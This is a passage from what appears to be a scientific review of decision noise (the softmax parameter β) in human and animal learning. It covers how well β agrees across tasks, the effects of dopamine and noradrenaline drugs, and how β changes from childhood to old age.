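The butterfly task shared more features with each of the other two tasks than those two shared with each other, which fits the pattern of coefficients. Three pairs are too few to show that task similarity explains the pattern, especially since the reversal and picture models also measured noise differently.

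Noise carried over between tasks about as well as the learning rate for wins, whose coefficients were 0.13, 0.23 and −0.07 in the same order. The learning rate for losses carried over less well. People who learned quickly from losses in the reversal task tended, if anything, to learn slowly from them in the picture task.

### How the model can hide agreement

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave people the Horizon Task, a restless bandit with four machines and a bandit with two machines, then repeated all three six weeks later. They analysed data from the 175 people who passed the checks in both sessions. The parameter closest to β is the weight on differences in value. They call it value-guided exploration, but a higher weight means that choices follow the values more closely.

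With the standard models, the retest ICC of this weight was 0.11 in the Horizon Task and 0.47 in each of the two bandits. If the two bandits measured the same stable trait with this reliability, their weights should correlate at about 0.47. They correlated at −0.17, so unreliable measurement alone cannot explain the lack of agreement between them.

Part of the problem was the model for the two-machine bandit. It includes the Thompson sampling term from Gershman's hybrid model, which divides the value difference by total uncertainty. In this task, that term was strongly correlated with the value difference itself, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, so one weight could rise and the other fall with little effect on the model's predictions. The two weights estimated for each person correlated at −0.88. In the first session, the average value weight was about zero because the fit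 had attributed the effect of value to the Thompson term.

In the Horizon Task, the standard measure is the difference between a person's weights in long and short games. Subtracting one weight from the other removes much of the variation they share but keeps the measurement error in both. If each weight has a reliability of 0.6, and the two have equal variance and correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is only (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

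Witte and colleagues then dropped the Thompson term and used only the long games of the Horizon Task. The ICC of the value weight rose to 0.61 in that task and fell slightly, to 0.41, in the two-machine bandit. The weights now agreed well enough across tasks for the researchers to extract a common factor, which estimates what the three weights share.

The factor's correlations with the individual weights (its loadings) were 0.60 for the Horizon Task, 0.54 for the two-machine bandit and 0.70 for the restless bandit, which imply correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between tasks. The factor itself correlated at 0.78 across the six weeks. That figure excludes much of the measurement error, so a score calculated for one person from these tasks would be less stable.

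The researchers revised the models after seeing the poor results, so the new correlations need testing in other people. But they had good reasons for the revisions, which show that a weak correlation between two fitted parameters can come from the models rather than the people.

A much simpler measure, the proportion of trials on which a person switched options, did well without any revision. It correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 between tasks and had retest ICCs of 0.56 to 0.69.

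However, large samples and good reliability do not guarantee strong agreement across tasks. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* compares five tasks in 548 people. Two were bandits, and the others involved gambles with stated odds, offers of reward for mental effort and judgements of moving dots. Most similar parameters did not correlate across tasks, and the only exceptions were among those resembling β. Retest reliability was good to excellent, so imprecise measurement is unlikely to be the main reason for so few correlations. Three of the five tasks required no learning about payoffs, which may partly explain the result.

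### A noise trait, or general ability?

The strongest correlations come from a smaller study, *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues, 2024). It analysed 93 people aged 12 to 42 who had done a go/no-go task, a reversal task and a task with two choices in sequence. The go/no-go model had separate sensitivities to good and bad outcomes instead of β. Sensitivity to good outcomes correlated at 0.47 with its counterpart in the reversal task, and at 0.43 and 0.52 with the two βs from the sequential task. Learning rates did not correlate across tasks.

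These figures do not control for age, but age probably explains little of them, because its correlation with sensitivity to good outcomes in the go/no-go task was only 0.24.

People who were more sensitive to good outcomes in the go/no-go task were less sensitive to bad ones in the reversal task, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in how consistently people acted on what they had learned would have made both sensitivities higher in the same people, so a better explanation is that some people were better at the tasks. Feedback was unreliable, so a single loss was often misleading, and people who responded to it strongly would give up good options too soon. In the go/no-go task, people who were more sensitive to bad outcomes did perform worse.

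Eckstein and colleagues found something similar when they looked for the main differences among their participants, using 54 measures of behaviour and model parameters. The largest component accounted for 25% of the variation. People who scored high on it chose correctly more often, missed fewer trials and responded faster, and their noise estimates were lower in all three tasks. The next two components accounted for another 15% and distinguished between the tasks. The noise parameters contributed to these components as well.

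They also tested whether noise in one task was more closely related to noise in another than to other parameters. In a regression, noise in the butterfly task had a coefficient of 0.14 with noise in the reversal task and −0.19 with the reversal model's habit term. Working memory parameters from the picture task also predicted noise in the butterfly task. Part of what β captured in one task therefore seems to be captured by different parameters in another, which is evidence against β measuring a single process across tasks.

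Moutoussis, Garzón and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity*, looked for differences between people that appeared across tasks. They analysed 32 measures from 830 people aged 14 to 24, who had completed seven tasks covering learning, planning, gambling, patience and trust. Only one factor drew on several tasks, and the researchers named it "decision acuity". People with high acuity made less noisy choices, learned faster and were more willing to wait for larger rewards.

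Acuity correlated at 0.68 between two sessions about 18 months apart, not far below the 0.77 for IQ. It also predicted how many points people won across the tasks, even after accounting for IQ. Combining many measures lets their errors partly cancel, which helps explain why acuity was more stable than most single parameters. But for 22 of the 32 measures, the factors accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

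Low noise is thus part of a broader pattern of good performance. The common factor in Witte and colleagues' data fits this pattern, since it correlated at 0.37 with working memory capacity. In their version of the Horizon Task, earlier payoffs did not stay on the screen, so all three bandit tasks required people to remember what they had won. Their models also assumed that everyone learned with the ideal settings for the task, so errors of memory or learning would look like noisy choice.

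That factor had no significant correlation with curiosity, openness, mood, or symptoms of anxiety and depression. A study of 175 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.21, so this one could have missed weaker correlations. Moutoussis and colleagues used a larger sample and a broader measure, and found that people with higher acuity reported better social functioning.

Ability and effort are hard to tell apart in these studies. Missed trials suggest a lack of effort, and a link with working memory suggests a difference in ability, but people who aren't trying also do badly on memory tests. Larger prizes should help separate the two, since they should mainly improve the performance of people who weren't trying.

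### Predicting a person without transferring β

If β carries over poorly, something else in a person's choices may carry over better. Higashi (2026), in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, tested this with 81 people who did two versions of a task. In each round, they made two choices in one version and three in the other before finding out whether they had won. Each choice made one of two possible next situations more likely, and these probabilities changed from time to time.

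The method uses three neural networks. One reduces a person's choices in the first version of the task to two numbers. Another converts these numbers into the settings of the third, which predicts the person's choices in the other version. Higashi trained the system on 80 people at a time and tested it on the one left out, so neither the training data nor the input included that person's choices in the version being predicted.

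The comparison model chose by softmax and learned by an extension of the delta rule that also accounts for later steps. Higashi fitted its four parameters, including β, to each person's choices in one version of the task and used them unchanged in the other. The networks predicted choices better than this model, whichever version was used for fitting (p < 0.001).

The networks' advantage may come mostly from a better account of how people behave in general, rather than from carrying over more information about the individual. A network also beat the learning model when neither had any information about the person, and the effect size was almost the same (0.143, compared with 0.142 for the transfer test).

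A separate test gives better evidence that individual differences carried over. Higashi used one person's two numbers to predict another person's choices, and the predictions got worse the further apart the two people's numbers were. When the networks performed the task, each network's rate of choosing the better final option also correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the person it imitated.

The two versions were much more alike than a butterfly task and a reversal task are, and people switched between them in random order, so anyone tired or bored that day was probably tired or bored in both. The two numbers also do not measure choice noise alone. When Higashi fed the networks choices from 1,000 simulated learners with known parameters, the numbers depended on the learning rate, β and the combination of the two.

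## Do noradrenaline and dopamine control decision noise?

Noradrenaline and dopamine are chemicals that some brain cells release to change how other cells respond. In several theories, one or the other sets β. If such a theory is right, a drug that acts on the chemical in question should change β but not the learning rate. The best-supported finding is that drugs that block dopamine make rats and mice choose less consistently. In people, dopamine drugs have mostly had no clear effect on β, and noradrenaline drugs have raised it in some studies and lowered it in others.

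### The theories

In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that four brain chemicals each control one part of a learning model. Dopamine carries the prediction error, acetylcholine sets the learning rate, serotonin sets how far ahead the learner looks, and noradrenaline sets β.

Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen's adaptive gain theory (2005) suggests how noradrenaline might control decision noise. Noradrenaline makes brain cells respond more strongly to their inputs. If cells respond twice as strongly to a difference in value, the effect on choice is the same as doubling β. But the cells also respond more strongly to irrelevant activity, so too much noradrenaline makes choices noisier. β should therefore be highest at intermediate levels of noradrenaline.

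The theory also distinguishes two patterns of firing in the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. Tonic firing is the steady background rate, and phasic firing comes in short bursts at important moments. Phasic bursts help an animal act on what it knows, while a high tonic rate makes it more likely to try something else. *An exploration-exploitation model based on norepinepherine and dopamine activity* (McClure, Gilzenrat and Cohen, 2005) combined this idea with dopamine-based learning. In this model, dopamine changes the strength of learned connections, and a higher tonic rate makes responses more variable.

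Adaptive gain theory is hard to test with drugs because a drug that raises noradrenaline should raise β in a drowsy person and lower it in someone who is already very alert. Unless researchers know how alert each person was before taking the drug, either result fits the theory.

The main proposal for dopamine concerns the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. Mark Humphries and colleagues simulated these structures in 2012 and found that raising the tonic dopamine level made choices more consistent, much as raising β does.

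Dopamine could also affect β through learning. Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues point out in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats* (2019) that a drug that shrinks the reward signal would have the same effect on choices as one that lowers β. This holds only if the drug shrinks the reward signal before the brain subtracts the expected value. If the drug instead shrinks the whole prediction error, values reach their usual level more slowly, as they would with a lower learning rate.

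The table shows the difference for a learner with α = 0.3 and β = 4. Option A always gives a reward of 1, and option B has a value of zero.

| | Chooses A after one win | Chooses A after many wins |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 77% | 98% |
| Drug halves the reward signal | 65% | 88% |
| Drug halves the prediction error | 65% | 98% |

The two effects look identical at first, so the most informative choices are those made after learning has levelled off.

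### Dopamine in animals

Cinotti and colleagues tested dopamine's role in decision noise with 24 rats that chose among three levers. In easy blocks, the best lever gave a reward on 87.5% of presses and the other two on 6.25%. In hard blocks, the figures were 62.5% and 18.75%. The best lever changed every 24 trials without warning. Before the test sessions, each rat received flupenthixol, which blocks the main types of dopamine receptor, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 mg per kilogram of body weight. Every rat received every dose.

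The drug made rats more likely to leave the best lever right after it had delivered a reward. This was still true in the last eight trials of each block, which suggests a lower β rather than slower learning. In the fitted models, β was indeed clearly lower at the two highest doses than without the drug, while the learning rate did not clearly change (p = 0.26).

Because α and β can trade off, the researchers also simulated rats in which only one of them changed with the dose. The fits correctly identified which parameter had changed in both cases. This is a better check than an ordinary recovery test because it tests the comparison the experiment was meant to make.

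The main model let the values of unchosen levers fade, which has an effect similar to habit, but it had no separate term for habit. The drug could therefore have lowered the fitted β by weakening the rats' tendency to repeat choices. Cinotti and colleagues also accept that the drug may have reduced motivation or attention. They cite similar results from two macaques, in which injecting a dopamine blocker into the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, made choices noisier without affecting learning.

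The main conflicting evidence comes from Jeff Beeler and colleagues (2010), who studied mice with a genetic change that leaves more dopamine between their brain cells. These mice chose high-effort options more often than ordinary mice did, and when the researchers fitted a model to the choices, they found a lower β, meaning more random choice. But these mice had had extra dopamine all their lives, so their brains may have adapted to it. Mice that minded effort less would also have chosen high-effort options more often, which could lower the fitted β even if their choices were no more random.

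### Dopamine in people

In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020), Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues gave 31 men a four-armed restless bandit task on three days, a week apart. On one day the men took 150 mg of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine. On another they took 2 mg of haloperidol, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors, and on the third a placebo.

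L-dopa reduced directed exploration, although the researchers had expected it to increase both directed and random exploration. The share of trials on which participants passed over the best machine to try the most uncertain one fell by 2.8 percentage points. L-dopa had no clear effect on β or on the tendency to repeat the last choice. Haloperidol changed none of these three parameters. Neither drug affected how much the men won or how often they switched.

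Their model could distinguish between noise, directed exploration and simple repetition, but it could not detect a change in learning because it used the same fixed learning settings for everyone. It also assumed that habits depended only on the most recent choice. When Tuzsus and colleagues refitted the placebo data, they found that people's habits depended on choices from several previous trials. If L-dopa strengthened these longer habits, the effect could have appeared in the original model as less interest in unfamiliar machines. The refit did not include the L-dopa sessions, so this remains possible.

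A genetic study found a different result. In the safe and risky bandit task, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared 89 people who had a gene variant linked to more dopamine in the prefrontal cortex with 27 who did not. Those with the variant had a lower β and a larger uncertainty bonus. L-dopa acts mainly on the striatum, so dopamine may have different effects there and in the prefrontal cortex. However, the difference in β was only just significant, and the two groups could also have differed in many other ways.

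### Pupils and noradrenaline drugs

The first human studies of noradrenaline and exploration relied mostly on pupil size as an indirect measure. Marieke Jepma and Sander Nieuwenhuis (2011) found that people's pupils were larger before exploratory choices in a restless bandit task, and that people with larger pupils had a lower β but not a larger information bonus. This fits the idea that noradrenaline controls random exploration in particular. But most participants had a negative bonus, and this kind of task confounds reward with uncertainty, so random and directed exploration were hard to separate.

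Pupil size is also an imprecise measure of noradrenaline. It predicted variation in learning in Findling and colleagues' experiment, and *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* (2026) links it to the value of mental control.

Drugs allow a more direct test. Jepma and colleagues tested reboxetine, which slows the removal of noradrenaline, and found no effect on exploration in two tasks, although the drug had clear physical effects.

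Christopher Warren and colleagues tried a similar drug, atomoxetine, in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017). They gave 22 people the drug in one session and a placebo in another, and tested them on the Horizon Task with 1, 6 or 11 free choices per game. They expected atomoxetine to increase random exploration, but the drug reduced it. The information bonus did not change.

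The table converts the paper's noise estimates to β. It shows β at the first free choice as a percentage of its value in one-choice games, so a lower percentage means more random exploration.

| Information about the two machines | Choices left | Placebo | Atomoxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 6 | 53% | 82% |
| Unequal | 11 | 54% | 71% |
| Equal | 6 | 65% | 61% |
| Equal | 11 | 44% | 62% |

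Atomoxetine weakened the effect of a longer horizon in three of the four comparisons, partly because choices in the one-choice games were already somewhat noisier on the drug (p = 0.07), which left less room for noise to increase. The overall effect was significant (p < 0.01), but the individual estimates came from a hierarchical fit that pulled people's values together within each condition, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

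Warren and colleagues suggest three explanations. People may have started on one side or the other of the theory's peak, atomoxetine may have strengthened bursts more than tonic firing, or its effects on other chemicals may have mattered. The drug raises dopamine as well as noradrenaline in parts of the brain, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed the choices.

Atomoxetine may also affect habits. *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making* reports that 40 mg of the drug made people's judgements of visual contrast depend less on their earlier choices. If the drug does the same in learning tasks, fitting a model without a habit term could make this effect look like a change in β.

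### The locus coeruleus in rats and mice

Animal experiments can target noradrenaline much more precisely. Tervo and colleagues (2014) had rats play against computer opponents that tried to predict their next choice. The rats found winning patterns against weak opponents but switched to choosing almost at random against the strongest, which is the best defence against a good predictor. Increasing noradrenaline release in the anterior cingulate cortex made the switch to random choice easier, and suppressing the release made it harder.

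This is good evidence that noradrenaline can make choices variable, but the variability may not be the kind β describes. β describes how closely an animal follows the values it is using, and a rat that stops using what it has learned about its opponent has changed strategy instead.

In 2017 Kane and colleagues used engineered receptors to raise tonic firing in the locus coeruleus of rats as they foraged, and the rats became more likely to abandon what they were doing. That result alone does not establish a lower β, since under the threshold rule for foraging, either noisy choices or a high threshold can make an animal leave a patch early. If the threshold is 5 and β is 1, the animal stays at a patch worth 7 on 88% of trials and at one worth 3 on 12%. Halving β changes these figures to 73% and 27%, so the animal leaves good patches too early and stays at poor ones too long. Raising the threshold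 to 6 instead, with β still at 1, gives 73% and 5%. Researchers therefore need to look at poor patches as well as good ones to distinguish the two explanations.

Phasic firing seems to have a different effect. In Breton Provencher (2022), mice responded to sounds of varying loudness. Bursts of firing before a response helped the mice carry it out, and bursts after a bad outcome made their next response more sensitive to the sound. A drug that affects noradrenaline throughout the brain may change both tonic and phasic firing, with opposite effects on β.

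### Testing both chemicals in one experiment

Magda Dubois and colleagues compared the two systems directly in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021). They gave 20 people 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors. Another 20 took 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, and 20 took a placebo. In each game, participants saw three trees and a few sample apples from some of them, then picked from the trees either once or six times. Some trees were clearly poor, and others were new.

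Dubois and colleagues used the poor trees to help separate softmax randomness from choices that ignore values altogether. They call these choices value-free random exploration and measure them with ε, as in epsilon-greedy choice. They also presented each game twice to check how consistently people chose.

People on propranolol picked the poor tree less often than people on placebo (p = 0.005), chose more consistently (p = 0.001) and had a lower ε (p = 0.002). Their interest in new trees did not change. Amisulpride had no clear effect on any of these measures.

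The best-fitting model combined ε with Thompson sampling and had no β. The second-best model combined ε with a softmax and an uncertainty bonus. Propranolol lowered ε in both models. In an ordinary softmax fit, the same change could have appeared as a higher β. All the information stayed on the screen, so differences in memory are unlikely to explain the result.

Value-free choices could be lapses rather than exploration, in which case propranolol may simply have made people less distractible. Dubois and colleagues argue against lapses because people picked the poor tree more often when they had six picks than when they had one, and did not pick it unusually fast. But the increase was barely significant (p = 0.049), and ε did not clearly rise across the whole group.

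In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) gave 69 people either one of the same two drugs, at the same dose, or a placebo. Participants picked apples from a tree whose yield kept falling, and decided when to spend 6 or 12 seconds moving to another. Neither drug clearly changed β. The learning rate was lower on amisulpride than on propranolol (p = 0.036), but its difference from placebo was not quite significant (p = 0.054).

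In a separate regression, rewards had a stronger effect on the decision to stay or leave in the amisulpride group than in the placebo group, and a slightly weaker effect in the propranolol group (p = 0.05). Cremer and colleagues interpret the weaker effect as a sign that propranolol made choices more random, the opposite of what Dubois and colleagues found. The evidence for this is weak, because the fitted β was almost identical on propranolol and placebo. The regression also accounted for differences between people in how often they switched but not in how strongly rewards affected them, so it probably understated the uncertainty about differences between groups.

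The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The effect on ε in Dubois and colleagues' study was 0.71 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.3. The effect on β in Cremer and colleagues' study was 0.01, with an interval from about −0.6 to 0.6. If the two parameters measure the same thing, a modest reduction in noise would fit both results.

Cremer and colleagues also measured pupil size before the task. Pupils shrank more on amisulpride than on placebo, but propranolol had no such effect. A change in pupil size therefore does not necessarily come from noradrenaline.

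*Dopamine and Norepinephrine Differentially Mediate the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff (2024)* reports the most complete comparison, in which mice performed a restless two-option bandit task under drugs that raised or lowered the activity of each system. Raising dopamine activity reduced exploration, and lowering it increased exploration. In the fitted models, these effects appeared as changes in decision noise, while the effects of the noradrenaline drugs, which differed between males and females, appeared as changes in sensitivity to outcomes.

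*Sex-correlated variability in exploration strategy in uncertain environments* (Chen, 2022) appears to describe the same experiment but interprets the dopamine result differently. Chen's model included a choice kernel, and the drug that activates dopamine receptors changed how quickly the kernel updated. Chen concluded that extra dopamine made the mice more likely to repeat choices whatever the outcome. Chen also notes that a task with only two options cannot separate directed from random exploration. The evidence that behaviour changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for which parameter caused the change.

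### What the fitted models could separate

The table shows which parameters changed in the rat and human studies. "Not fitted" means the model had no free parameter for that influence, so a drug's effect on it could have appeared in another column.

| Study and drug | Noise | Learning rate | Repeating or staying | Unfamiliar options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinotti and colleagues, flupenthixol | β fell | No clear change | Not fitted separately | No clear change |
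| Chakroun and colleagues, L-dopa | No clear change | Not fitted | No clear change | Bonus fell |
| Chakroun and colleagues, haloperidol | No clear change | Not fitted | No clear change | No clear change |
| Warren and colleagues, atomoxetine | β fell less with a longer horizon | Not fitted | Not fitted | No clear change |
| Dubois and colleagues, propranolol | ε fell | Not fitted | Not fitted | No clear change |
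| Cremer and colleagues, propranolol | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Not fitted |
| Cremer and colleagues, amisulpride | No clear change | Lower than on propranolol | No clear change | Not fitted |

None of these studies estimated all four influences in one model. The most repeated result is that blocking dopamine makes animals' choices more variable, which separate groups found in rats, mice and monkeys. No noradrenaline drug has had such consistent effects. The only human result that another team retested with the same drug and dose was propranolol's effect on noise, and they did not clearly replicate it.

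Dose may explain why dopamine blockers have had little effect on β in people. Chakroun and colleagues note that a low dose of a D2 blocker can increase dopamine release, because it also blocks receptors that cells use to limit their own output. Their 2 mg of haloperidol may therefore have raised dopamine activity in some men and lowered it in others. Cinotti and colleagues cite a human study by Eisenegger and colleagues in which a strong dose of another D2 blocker, sulpiride, increased exploration without affecting learning. Giving each person several doses, as Cinotti and colleagues did with rats, would show whether the effect on β reverses as the dose rises.

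## How does decision noise change from childhood to old age?

Children and adolescents usually have a lower fitted β than young adults, so their choices look more random. It is less clear when β stops rising. Part of the rise may come from changes in how people learn and how strongly unfamiliar options attract them. In older adults, two studies found no clear change in β, but a third reported noisier choices.

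### How consistent the finding is

Later papers often cite a 2019 review by Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley for this pattern. Nussenbaum (2022), for instance, cites it along with five individual studies as evidence that children and adolescents tend to explore more than adults. *Longitudinal Changes in Value-based Learning in Middle Childhood* (2023), however, describes the age patterns for both β and the learning rate as mixed.

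Most studies that compare adolescents with adults find that adolescents make noisier choices. Bolenz and colleagues describe two in which adolescents had a lower β, one using a reversal task and the other the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose among decks of cards that bring wins and losses. Waltmann (2023) lists these two and two others with similar results, including one by Eckstein's group in which choices became less noisy between the ages of 8 and 17.

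Differences in decision noise between age groups are modest compared with those between people of the same age. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* reports on 388 people aged 11 to 35 who did a reversal task with three options. Older participants made more greedy choices, but the correlation with age was only 0.29, so age accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation between age and total reward was 0.16.

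### From five to fifty-five

*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) covers the widest age range. It combines three experiments in which 281 people aged 5 to 55 searched for rewards on a grid of 64 tiles. They had 25 choices per round, and neighbouring tiles had similar payoffs, so a good tile was a clue that others might be nearby.

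In the model, a payoff from one tile changes the expected payoffs of others according to their distance d:

similarity = exp(−d² / 2λ²)

The parameter λ measures how far people generalise. With λ = 0.5, adjacent tiles have a similarity of 0.14, so one says little about the next. With λ = 1, the figure is 0.61. The model then adds an uncertainty bonus φ to each tile's expected payoff and puts the totals through a softmax. (The paper uses β for the bonus and τ for 1/β.)

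All three parameters changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off. The table converts the fitted slopes to yearly changes.

| Parameter | Change in childhood | Age at which it levelled off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| β | Rose about 80% a year | 7.7 (6.9 to 8.8) |
| Uncertainty bonus, φ | Fell about 32% a year | 9.1 (7.4 to 11.4) |
| Generalisation, λ | Rose about 8% a year | 12.7 (7.7 to 19.8) |

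The yearly rise in β is imprecise, with an interval of roughly 28% to 186%.

Random choice cannot explain everything the youngest children did. Someone picking tiles at random would open about 21 different ones in 25 choices, but the five- and six-year-olds opened more. They also preferred tiles next to the one they had just chosen. In the two youngest groups, the average reward fell towards the end of a round, and only a model with an uncertainty bonus reproduced this. The extra searching didn't help them find better tiles, since the highest payoff people found rose with age.

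Leaving the bonus out of the model would make this change look like a change in noise. Suppose a familiar tile is worth 0.7, and an unfamiliar one is worth 0.5 and has an uncertainty of 0.5. A child and an adult both have a β of 10, but the child's φ is 0.6 and the adult's is 0.1. The child picks the familiar tile 27% of the time and the adult picks it 82% of the time. Fitting a model without the bonus would give a β of 7.5 for the adult and 0, the lowest value allowed, for the child.

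Giron and colleagues also tested a popular comparison between growing up and simulated annealing, a computer search method. The search starts at a high "temperature", at which it often accepts changes that make the solution worse, and accepts fewer of them as the temperature falls. In the simplest version of the comparison, the temperature is 1/β and falls as children get older. Giron and colleagues propose that development instead resembles a search for good values of all three parameters, with large adjustments early in life and small ones later.

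To test this, they calculated the average reward for a million combinations of parameters. They then started several cooling algorithms from the five- and six-year-olds' estimates. The most successful algorithm changed the parameters much as they changed from younger to older participants, although adults ended up with less generalisation and a smaller bonus. No algorithm earned reliably more than adults aged 25 to 55.

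I find this a useful description but weak evidence about the mechanism. The algorithms started from the children's parameters and moved towards higher rewards, and adults do well at the task, so some similarity was almost guaranteed. Many abilities also improve quickly in childhood and then level off, without any search through possible settings.

### Changes during adolescence

Other tasks suggest that adolescents are noisier than adults, which they should not be if β levels off at about age eight. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022) gave the apple-picking task from their propranolol study to 97 young people in London: 26 children aged 8 or 9, 38 early adolescents aged 12 or 13, and 33 late adolescents aged 16 or 17.

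The late adolescents had a lower rate of picks that ignored value (ε) than either younger group, and the two younger groups did not clearly differ. The late adolescents also picked the obviously poor tree less often. Both results held after the researchers controlled for IQ. Age made no clear difference to how much participants favoured new trees.

These results don't directly contradict the early plateau in β, because the best model had no β, as in the propranolol study. Participants also received the same £7 voucher however well they did, so late adolescents may have been more willing to try hard for no extra reward.

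*Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* (Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 adolescents aged 12 to 15 with 35 adults aged 18 to 29. In one task, participants chose between two boxes in blocks of 20 trials. The boxes' average payoffs differed by 10 or 20 points and stayed the same within each block.

People have less reason to explore as they learn which box is better, so the researchers tested a softmax in which β could change with the trial number, t. A function with the properties they describe is

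β_t = θ(t/10)^c

where θ is the value of β on trial 10. If c = 0.5, β more than quadruples between trials 1 and 20. If c = 0, it stays constant. The formula doesn't contain the person's uncertainty, only the number of trials so far.

The table gives each model's score, where lower is better.

| Learning rule | Adolescents, constant β | Adolescents, changing β | Adults, constant β | Adults, changing β |
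|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | 4,066 | 3,904 | 3,992 | 3,596 |
| Separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors | 3,996 | 3,866 | 3,932 | 3,587 |
| Kalman filter | 4,004 | 3,904 | 3,865 | 3,548 |
| Learning rate that depends on recent surprises | 4,066 | 3,904 | 3,962 | 3,513 |

Letting β change during a block improved every model for both adolescents and adults. In the best models, β rose during the block and was lower in adolescents than in adults halfway through. β may have risen because people explored less, but it would also rise if the models estimated people's values poorly at first and better later.

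A second task helps explain the difference between the groups. Participants repeatedly estimated the average of a series of numbers, so the researchers could measure learning rates without a choice rule. Adolescents' learning rates fell less as the series went on, as if they expected the average to drift, although the researchers had told everyone that it would not.

People who seemed to expect more drift in this task also had a lower β in the choice task (correlation −0.33, controlling for age group). Expected drift statistically accounted for part of the age difference in β. Someone who thinks payoffs may change has a reason to keep checking the worse box, so some of the adolescents' apparent noise may come from mistakenly expecting drift. The same correlation could also arise if some participants answered carelessly in both tasks.

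### Why the young look noisier

Exploration could be more useful to the young because they have more to learn and more time to use what they learn. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* argues that variable choices let adolescents try a wider range of behaviours. This benefit might appear only outside the laboratory, so failing to find it in a short game would not rule it out.

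Purposeful exploration within a game should disappear when only one pick remains, because the player can't use the information later in that game. Participants in Dubois and colleagues' study had a higher ε when they had six picks than when they had one, but the difference between age groups was not clearly larger in the six-pick games (p = 0.449). The younger groups were therefore more random even when they had no use for the information, which suggests that much of their extra randomness was not a strategy for that game.

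Limited memory may also help explain age differences in decision noise. Raab (2022) studied how people work out whether their actions affect what happens. Younger participants relied on evidence from random exploration, while older ones used what they knew about the task to choose informative tests. Improvements in working memory statistically accounted for this shift.

Unsteady movements can also look like exploration. In *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, 385 people, from three-year-olds to adults, moved a cartoon penguin across a scene and saw a short animation if it ended up in a good place. Older participants' movements were less noisy, but they changed their aim more after a failure. Young children were therefore more variable overall but explored less when it would have helped. When the targets were separate and the rewards fully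 reliable, children aged 3 to 8 learned as well as adults.

A model that suits adults may fit children badly. Giron and colleagues' model was more accurate for older participants, and for five- and six-year-olds it was not clearly better than the competing models. Jepma and colleagues' best models gave adults' choices an average probability of 0.78 and adolescents' choices only 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5). The best learning rule also differed between the two groups.

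A model may predict children's choices poorly because it is wrong or because the children really choose at random. Presenting the same game twice, as Wang and Wilson did with students, would help distinguish these explanations. If children's unexpected choices are more repeatable than adults', the model is missing a rule that the children follow.

### Older adults

Dopamine function declines with age, and some theories hold that this makes the brain's signals less distinct from background noise. Bolenz and colleagues note that, if so, β should change in old age. In *Attenuation of dopamine-modulated prefrontal value signals underlies probabilistic reward learning deficits*, de Boer, Axelsson and colleagues (2017) tested 30 younger and 30 older adults on a two-option restless bandit for 220 trials. They also used brain scans to measure responses to value and the availability of D1 dopamine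 receptors.

Older adults chose the truly better option on 53% of trials and younger adults on 59%. The two groups switched about equally often, but a larger share of the younger adults' switches were to the option they should have valued more (68% versus 57%). Yet β did not clearly differ between the groups (p = 0.76), and neither did any other parameter of the best model, which included a response to uncertainty about the option not chosen last. Nearly everyone avoided uncertainty, and older adults did so about as much as younger ones.

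The scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks the value of choices, followed expected reward less closely in older adults. People with a stronger value signal won more money, even after controlling for age. The signal was stronger in people with more available D1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

A weaker value signal would seem likely to lower β, so it is odd that β was no lower in older adults. Other parameters in the model may have captured their difficulty instead. In a delta-rule model, which fitted less well, younger adults had a higher learning rate. D1 availability was not clearly related to β either, just as most dopamine drugs have had no clear effect on β in younger people.

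Lin, Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Intact reinforcement learning in healthy ageing*, also found no clear age difference in β or the learning rate. Participants moved through a network of ten pictures by clicking one of four discs under each picture, and tried to reach a goal picture as often as possible. The first experiment had 40 older adults (average age 69) and 30 younger adults, and the second had 20 older adults (average age 66) and 20 younger adults.

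In the first experiment, younger adults reached the goal more often in the time allowed, mainly because they responded faster. Over the first 58 choices, the two groups did about equally well. In the second experiment, younger adults did better only when there was a six-second wait between pictures, which the researchers think was most likely an effect of memory.

These null results don't rule out a real difference. With groups this small, each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. Lin and colleagues' first experiment also provided little information about β, because its 58 choices were spread over 36 combinations of picture and disc, or fewer than two per combination.

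In *How age affects reinforcement learning*, Lerner, Sojitra and Gluck (2018) combined choice data, genetic tests and learning models. They found that decision noise increased with age and attributed the increase to causes other than dopamine. They linked dopamine to the balance between learning from rewards and learning from punishments.

### Comparing different people at different ages

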